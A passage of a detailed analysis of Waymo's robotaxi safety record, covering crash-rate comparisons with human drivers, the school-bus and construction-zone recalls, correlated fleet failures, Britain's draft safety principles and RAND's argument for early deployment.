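Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. The human benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown is 4.8.

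The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers divided the reported injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. They did not make this adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's crash rates were significantly lower than human drivers' for all three outcomes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo, though some types are so rare that a moderate increase could go undetected.

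### The figures to June 2026

Waymo updates this comparison on its safety page. The totals in the first three rows below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes:

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
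| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The correction for unreported crashes explains little of this difference. Without it, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower. Three serious crashes is a small number, but the gap is so large that, allowing only for chance, the reduction is still between about 85% and 99%.

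An earlier edition of Waymo's page, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, gave a 92% reduction in serious crashes. That also implied three serious crashes, so the fleet apparently drove another 100 million miles without adding one, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. The count may still rise because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports. If it can't get a report before publication, it marks the case as unknown, which is most likely with recent cases.

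Subtracting the older injury figures from the newer ones gives about 0.61 injury crashes per million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.71 before. These rates show no sign that rapid growth has made the cars worse. However, the totals combine every version of the software. The fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week, so an update that doubled the injury rate for a week would add fewer than three crashes to the 183.

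### A count by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers judged the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo for its mileage. Two of them had earlier worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for such studies.

Until June 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers don't call the police about that, so Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 977 incidents from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed about a quarter, mostly because they were not really crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened while a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported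 only 22% of the rest to the police.

The answer matters enormously. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a driver in that period, and human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles outside freeways:

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
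| Those a person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row includes scrapes that human drivers wouldn't report, so it can't be used to compare safety, but it shows how a critic could get an alarming number from public data. Teoh and colleagues used the second row, where the 68% reduction has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. They pooled the cities by human mileage, and weighting them by Waymo's mileage instead gives 67%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

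The two analyses' results differ much more for San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds and about 76% fewer with injuries. Waymo's human benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' benchmark is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes unreported crashes and gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues' benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland.

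If we correct the IIHS benchmark for unreported crashes, it is 1.87, and Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 64% lower instead of 90%. Waymo's approach is probably more accurate, since its cars drove mainly within the city itself in those years. But San Francisco accounts for about 59% of the injury crashes Waymo estimates it has avoided and only 30% of the miles, so the overall result depends heavily on that one benchmark. Waymo publishes the underlying data by small area, so outsiders can check the weighting.

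### Fault, newer cars and empty seats

Waymo counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, whoever caused it, and says that fault is a legal question. Teoh and colleagues roughly judged from the descriptions that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in five more.

Many of the others were rear-end collisions. One worry about robotaxis is that they brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind, which is why Uber had delayed its software's emergency braking. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice and were hit from behind 13 times. They were hit at a 40% lower rate than human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. So there is no evidence here that Waymo's cars provoke such crashes, but the data don't firmly establish that they are hit less often either.

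Insurance claims also provide evidence about fault, because a third-party liability claim is a demand for compensation from somebody who blames the insured car. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. They did this twice. The first comparison covered 3.8 million miles, over which Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles in four cities, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that it found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims.

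The second study also addressed the complaint that Waymo compares new, expensive cars with everything on the road. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average, so the age of the car doesn't explain most of Waymo's advantage. The comparison is good evidence on that point, but Waymo's staff took part in it and those model years are no longer the newest.

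Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a stronger version of the complaint, that the figures mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes. That would reduce total crashes by about one-eighth. It could not explain a 96% drop in injury crashes at intersections, where Waymo says current driver aids have not yet made a significant difference.

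The dispute about roads is harder to settle. Both analyses exclude freeways for human drivers, which is fair because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the IIHS study period and have driven few freeway miles since. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, though the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human crashes. If Waymo's cars mostly keep to slow streets, that may explain some of the reduction in severe injuries. However, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, which suggests that its cars do more of their driving at night, when human crash rates are higher. Researchers can't correct for either difference because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit or hour for these cities. Waymo's weighting by location probably captures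 part of the difference between streets, but it can't show how the cars would perform in snow, since none of the cities gets much.

Robotaxis also drive around empty, with nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars had no occupants. If their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, Waymo's rate of crashes with known or possible injuries would have been about 66% lower than the human rate instead of 75% lower. Waymo makes a good point that airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

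### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate fatality rate because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. But that rate counts each death once, no matter how many vehicles were in the crash. In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, which is the number to compare with fatal crashes that involved a Waymo car in any way.

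At least two fatal crashes have involved a Waymo, both in 2025. In San Francisco in January, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe in September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider.

Two fatal crashes is fewer than the six expected at the human rate, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. A third fatal crash would raise that 6% to 15%, and one crash instead of two would lower it to less than 2%, so a single collision that somebody else caused can change the conclusion. Leaving out crashes that other people caused would not help unless researchers did the same for the human drivers.

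Other evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Their serious-injury crashes are 95% rarer, and they avoid speeding, drunkenness and distraction, which cause many road deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these reconstructions contain only the mistakes people make, so a failure peculiar to software, like the Cruise dragging, could not appear in them.

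### The child in Santa Monica

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo defends including them because the comparison is meant to show how road safety changes when its cars replace the drivers who are there now. To judge single situations, Waymo also uses a stricter standard called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a modelled driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. Waymo can't turn NIEON into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

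In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. According to Waymo, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The company estimated, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

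The two speeds imply a difference in reaction time. If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 0.8 g, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 10.6 feet, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 3.9 feet. The car would therefore have begun braking 6.7 feet earlier, or just over a quarter of a second at 17 mph, which is plausible for a computer that monitors the road continuously.

Critics object that a careful driver would already have been going slower, with a school nearby and cars double-parked along the street. The model doesn't test this, because it gives the human driver the same 17 mph as the car, but the same arithmetic gives the speed at which a driver could have stopped in time. A driver who took one second to react would have stopped just short of the child from about 14 mph. For reaction times between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds, that speed is between about 13 and 15 mph. On these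 assumptions, driving 3 mph slower would have helped the child more than the car's faster reaction did.

Many human drivers would have passed that SUV at 17 mph or more, so the crash is compatible with Waymo's cars being safer than the average driver. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare a self-driving car with either how people actually drive or how well a person could drive. The crash statistics make only the first comparison. To make the second, an analyst has to decide what a careful driver would have done before the child appeared, which Waymo's model left out.

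### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee supervising from the front passenger seat. Like Waymo, it has to report crashes to NHTSA. But companies do not have to report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often the other companies' cars crash per mile.

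Tesla publishes the distance between crashes for customers who use its driver-assistance software, but this figure can't be compared directly with Waymo's crash rate. Tesla's customers sit behind the wheel and correct some of the software's errors, whereas Waymo's rate is for cars with nobody there to intervene. Many of the customers' miles are also on freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Outsiders would need the mileage of Tesla's robotaxis alone, split into miles with and without an employee on board, as well as usable crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all their crash descriptions and the whole of some, which makes it difficult to separate scrapes from crashes that a person would report.

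If Tesla released the figures, a first comparison with human drivers would not take long. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By RAND's formula, about 920,000 driverless miles there without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that Tesla's cars have a lower injury-crash rate than the benchmark.

Researchers can already compare the mix of crash types without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for the driverless cars of every company that reported crashes between 2021 and 2024, before Tesla's service began. The method can show, for example, that an unusually large share of one company's crashes happen at intersections, but it doesn't measure how often that company's cars crash. Two fleets could have the same mix even if one crashed ten times as often per mile.

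## Waymo's school-bus and roadworks failures: faults that returned after repair

Crash statistics leave out cases where a car drives dangerously but hits nobody. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. In 2026 they also drove into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. Waymo updated the whole fleet's software after each problem, but similar incidents followed.

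### How a software update affected school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document with which it opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

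Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour before that release.

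Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall Waymo filed on 10 December therefore required no workshop visits. The company attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

### More violations in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could check whether the repair had worked. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that on 20 November the district's lawyer complained of five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that the updates were in place. This was weak evidence against the repair, because some cars did not get the new software until 17 November. But the district had counted 20 violations in total by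 1 December and 24 by mid-January.

Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, citing the lawyer's letter, reports that the district had been recording about 1.5 violations a week before the repair. It had cited 19 in all by then, and five more followed over the next eight weeks, which included the winter holidays. The update probably helped but did not remove the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

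The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for just over eight hours each school day, but Waymo refused. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025), the company pointed to its much lower rate of injury crashes. That record matters because some of its passengers would otherwise have travelled in cars driven by people. But an overall average can hide a specific danger, which Koopman calls a risk hot spot.

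Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, a little over 7,000 times a year in Austin, or roughly 195 times a week over a school year of about 36 weeks. Waymo's cars did so 1.5 times a week, about 0.8% of the total. If they made up less than 0.8% of the traffic around the buses, they did worse than local drivers. Their share was probably smaller than that, because Waymo had only about 3,000 driverless cars across all its cities.

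On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to formally review whether a repair was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's document, notes that the total number of incidents is confidential and that a query is not a finding that the repair failed.

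Even if most of the incidents happened after the repair, the rate per mile may not have risen. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair, whereas NHTSA's later period covers nearly a year, during which the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled. If, for example, the cars drove six times as many miles during school terms after the repair as before it, an equal number of incidents in the two periods would mean that the rate per mile had fallen by 83%. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change unless NHTSA releases the incident counts and mileage.

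### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later violations had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. Its software then prompted a remote assistant, an employee who can advise a car but does not drive it, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

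The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not explain the assistant's answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four while the Waymo car was waiting and one just behind it. There was no crash.

The software had correctly stopped the car and requested help, but a person's wrong answer overrode its warning, as happened when the sepsis nurses answered "no infection suspected". Waiting for the bus to drive off would have caused only a short delay, so one mistaken answer should not have been enough to send the car past it. Waymo could, for example, require a second person's answer whenever the car's sensors still indicate a possible school bus.

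### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The known incidents around roadworks and police cars began the following April:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
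| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 5 November | Route 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Entered an active construction closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | 1 | Tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic |

Another recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the details for April and May. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to make the cars more aware of closures. A month later, seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

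Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his robotaxi sped up in a construction zone that May, with police in the distance. He remembered telling his fiancée, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo."

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its procedures so that cars would be less likely to enter planned closures and remote assistants could help more if a car entered one. Every car had the update by 29 June. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July.

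On 11 November, after the two incidents earlier that month, California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The DMV stressed that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and repairs, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

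Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. When the press reported the ban on 17 and 18 November, Waymo was still working with the DMV to resume service and was testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman welcomed the ban as firmer than earlier responses, and Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context.

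The absence of injuries is weak evidence that driving into roadworks is safe. The recall filing mentions no collisions in April or May, so I assume that none of the 16 incursions in the table caused one. By RAND's formula for clean records, even if each incursion had a 17% chance of causing a collision, there would still be a 5% chance that all 16 would end without one. The true uncertainty is larger, because several cars entering the same roadworks on the same day are not independent tests.

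### Why the repairs did not hold

"Passing a stopped school bus" covers several failures. In the fault behind the first recall, cars that had stopped or were stopping drove on too early. But Austin's transport director said that some cars had not stopped at all, and in January a person gave a car the wrong answer. Correcting how the software weighs a bus's right of way would not have prevented either failure. Roadworks failures also vary. Information about planned closures can keep a car away from a closed ramp in Phoenix, but it won't help a car that misreads a line of cones.

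Engineers can retrain the model on examples of each failure, but the model may learn to rely on features those examples happen to share, such as a particular sign or cone spacing, and misread scenes that lack them. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published the technical cause of the November incidents, so it isn't clear whether this happened on Route 101.

Repairs can also create new errors. Suppose an old version of the software mishandles 100 out of 10,000 recorded situations and a new version mishandles 80. The new version may have corrected 50 of the old errors and introduced 30 others, which software engineers call regressions. In conventional software a programmer can often trace which functions a change will affect, but in a neural network the same adjustable numbers contribute to the output in many situations. Retraining the network to handle cones better may therefore slightly change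 what it does near a parked truck.

The school-bus fault was a regression of this general kind, although Waymo's filing does not specify whether the August change involved a retrained network. The engineers changed the system's predictions, and a part they had not changed began to cause illegal manoeuvres. They could have tested the new predictions in isolation and found them more accurate on average. The fault appeared only when the predictions interacted with the rule about priority vehicles at a stopped school bus.

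Both recalls also involved a conflict between two sensible aims. A car should not block a bus, but it has to wait for a school bus that is loading. It should avoid hazards on the freeway, but it should not enter a closed lane to do so. Engineers can give one aim more weight, but this risks causing the opposite error. A car that slows whenever it might be in roadworks will sometimes slow down in front of fast traffic because of cones left behind on the shoulder.

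Tests can miss faults that remain after a repair. Waymo's engineers validated the November update before releasing it. In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two cars, and two or three more violations followed. If each car approached a bus every two minutes, the session would have produced 240 trials. Even if the cars had passed every trial, the result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

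The real rate was probably far lower. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). If there were 2,000 encounters a week, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of less than one in 1,000, though unrecorded violations elsewhere would raise it. To show a rate below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. A simulator can produce that many quickly, but it can only include the kinds of encounters its engineers think of.

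### The same fault in every car

Waymo estimated in both recall filings that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. As at Cruise, the failures were correlated. If the software mishandles a situation in one car, it will probably mishandle it in the others. Human drivers' mistakes can be correlated too, as when a badly marked closure misleads several people or one driver follows another past a school bus, but one driver's distraction doesn't make drivers in other cities more distracted.

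Correlated failures can make the worst day much worse without changing the average failure rate. If a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each has a 0.1% chance of getting stuck on any given day, an average of one car gets stuck per day, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, ten or more cars get stuck on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If they are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 get stuck together about once every 2.7 years.

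The school-bus failures happened at different times and places, but a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave many Waymo cars the same problem at once when the traffic lights went dark. Cars stalled and blocked streets, and Waymo suspended its service. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so these figures are less certain than those in the recall filings.

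A single stalled car is usually a recoverable failure, because a remote assistant can advise it or a worker can move it. Recovery is harder when many cars need help at once. Suppose 20 remote assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, the assistants receive about 17 a minute and can keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask every two minutes, they receive 500 a minute, more than 12 times what they can answer. In the formula for expected harm, the power cut therefore raises both the number of errors and the chance that each one goes uncorrected.

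Correlated failures also make the mileage statistics harder to interpret, because RAND's calculation treats every mile as independent. Millions of ordinary miles are little evidence of how the cars handle a power cut, because the whole fleet may have been through only one. Similarly, the seven cars that entered roadworks on 18 May are weaker evidence of how often the fault occurs than seven separate incidents would be.

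### What a fleet-wide repair can do

Shared software also lets a company correct every car's behaviour in days. Waymo updated about 3,000 cars in 12 days in November 2025 and nearly 3,900 in two weeks the following June. No training programme could change how thousands of people drive that fast. Austin recorded 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes of its school buses a year before it put cameras on them in 2024. The cameras and citations cut that number by roughly 30% to 40%, but thousands of people there still break the law each year.

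Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no school-bus citations since March. If the company's claim is correct, the later changes probably worked much better than the first repair. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between the start of April and early November. At the rate of the eight weeks after the lawyer's letter, the district would have recorded about 12 violations in that time, and chance alone would almost never reduce that number to zero. However, citations are an incomplete measure in cities whose buses have no cameras, and Waymo may have achieved part of the improvement by rerouting its cars.

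The freeway evidence is less encouraging, because the known incursions into roadworks fell on too few days to tell a partial repair from chance. Waymo disclosed 13 dated incursions from about the first six months of freeway service, and three are known from about four months after the June repair. That is about two-thirds fewer per month, but the 13 happened on three days and the later three on one.

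Software that reaches every car quickly also spreads new faults quickly. A company can limit this by trying an update on a small part of the fleet first, but a small trial can easily miss rare faults. The fault that caused 1.5 violations a week in Austin would have caused one about every seven weeks if the software had been on only a tenth of Waymo's cars. Waiting that long before each wider release would have given the engineers a better chance of catching the August fault, but it would have kept the November repair from most of the fleet until after Christmas.

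## How safe is safe enough: the British law, public surveys and the critics

Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but they have also driven past school buses and into roadworks. Whether such a fleet is safe enough depends on the standard. Britain wrote a standard into law before any driverless taxi service had started there.

### The careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to publish the principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe. These must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

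The average driver would be a lower standard, because the average includes impaired and distracted drivers. The Act does not quantify the difference, but it could be large. Suppose such drivers do 10% of all driving and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. If careful drivers have one crash per million miles, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. A car 10% safer than average then has 1.71 crashes per million miles, 71% more than a careful driver.

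The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026, in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act permits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had wanted a higher standard. The department replied that nobody had defined one in a measurable way, and that a planned United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same standard as the draft. The department also expected stricter British rules to delay the cars and their safety benefits.

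The consultation ran until 9 September, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), which expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027. The technology trade association techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that in October the department still had to analyse the responses. The government aims to have the whole framework working in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

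London's first robotaxis, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched in September 2026, still have a person at the wheel. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that they operate under ordinary minicab licences, which require a driver, and that no company has used the permit for driverless taxis that Britain introduced in May. Waymo has been testing in London too, but Auto Express doesn't expect its service before 2027 (*Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*). LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that the transport secretary met the company in November to discuss the trials, shortly after California barred its cars from freeways.

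### Judging a car by its behaviour

Most of the draft's ten principles describe how a careful driver behaves. A car should obey traffic law, stay under control, respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather and be predictable to others. It should be safe around emergency services and vulnerable road users, and drive itself only in the conditions its designers intended.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For some years, British trials will be too small to show whether a car meets one, and crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems collecting the data. These are good reasons, since RAND calculated that comparing death rates would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

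In judging behaviour, the department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This kind of inference works fairly well for a human learner, because an examiner can assume the learner knows what a flooded road or a parade is. But a learned system may pass every test and still fail in a rare situation.

The minister must also report on the fleet's performance every year. Under the tenth principle, any comparison should be with British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. That is the right comparison for this standard, but the mileage data for it is lacking, as it was for Waymo's model of an attentive driver. The annual reports will probably have to compare the cars with average drivers and estimate how much better careful drivers would do.

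The law firm Stewarts considers some of the draft's wording too weak. Under the draft, cars should "seek to" minimise risk and be "considerate" around pedestrians and cyclists. Clinch and Chamberlayne write in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the firm asked for a duty to take active steps, though they concede that this may be too ambitious for the first years. techUK supports the draft and wants regulators to apply the principles flexibly.

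### The American recall test

American recalls use a different test, the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman explains in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a recall starts with a specific defect, such as brakes that don't work well enough, and a specific remedy. A car that crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason does not get recalled.

A car can pass either test and fail the other. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old, reacting quickly but missing subtle signs of danger. The roads might become much more dangerous, because today most drivers are older and compensate for the mistakes of the young, yet the cars would have no defect to repair. Conversely, Waymo recalled its whole fleet over school buses while its cars were having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

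### The case for not waiting

Many supporters of early deployment think an automated vehicle is safe enough if it has a positive risk balance, meaning that it does no more harm overall than comparable human drivers. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, said in 2016 that waiting for perfect cars would mean waiting a very long time, and asked how many lives the country might lose in the meantime.

Kalra and Groves tried to estimate that number in a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios that varied how fast the cars improve, how fast people adopt them, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's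 *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People trust them more, so the cars do 80% of driving after only 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

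A simple formula shows where the difference comes from:

**lives saved in a year = deaths without automated cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are**

Suppose there would be 37,000 deaths a year without automated cars, about the number in 2016, and let the share of miles and the safety of the cars rise in straight lines. The formula then gives these totals:

| Cars go on sale | How much safer than the average driver | Lives saved by 2070 |
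|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10%, rising to 90% by 2035 | 780,000 |
| 2020 | 10%, rising to 90% only by 2070 | 550,000 |
| 2020 | 10%, with no improvement | 90,000 |
| 2040 | 90% | 400,000 |
| 2030 | 90% | 670,000 |
| 2025 | 90% | 800,000 |

RAND's own totals are higher because its scenario assumes that Americans will drive more, but the ratio between its two policies is almost the same, at 1.9 to 1.

The result holds even if the cars improve slowly. If they took 50 years to become 90% safer, starting in 2020 would still save more lives than waiting until 2040. The result fails if they stop improving early, because cars that levelled off at less than about 46% safer would save fewer lives than near-perfect cars introduced 20 years later. RAND thinks this is unlikely because the cars improve by driving, so holding them back would also slow their progress. But more driving improves the software only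 if the company finds the faults and repairs them successfully.

The length of the wait matters at least as much. RAND's example assumes a 20-year delay, which makes waiting look very harmful. If five more years of work had produced a car that was 90% safer, and people had adopted it as fast as in RAND's second scenario, waiting would have saved slightly more lives than starting at once. With the slower adoption of the first scenario, it would have saved about 110,000 fewer. RAND's argument is therefore strong against demanding near-perfection however long it takes, but much weaker against a delay of a few years that makes the cars much safer.

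### If early deaths turn people against the cars

Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, which might cause "the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right safety threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

In the simplified model, starting in 2020 would save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of a backlash was nearly 50% or higher. This assumes that a backlash would end the technology for good and that near-perfect cars would never provoke one. A shorter delay is easier to justify. Delaying the start and everything else by five years would mean about 130,000 more deaths by 2070. That would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a permanent backlash from 30% to less than about 15%.

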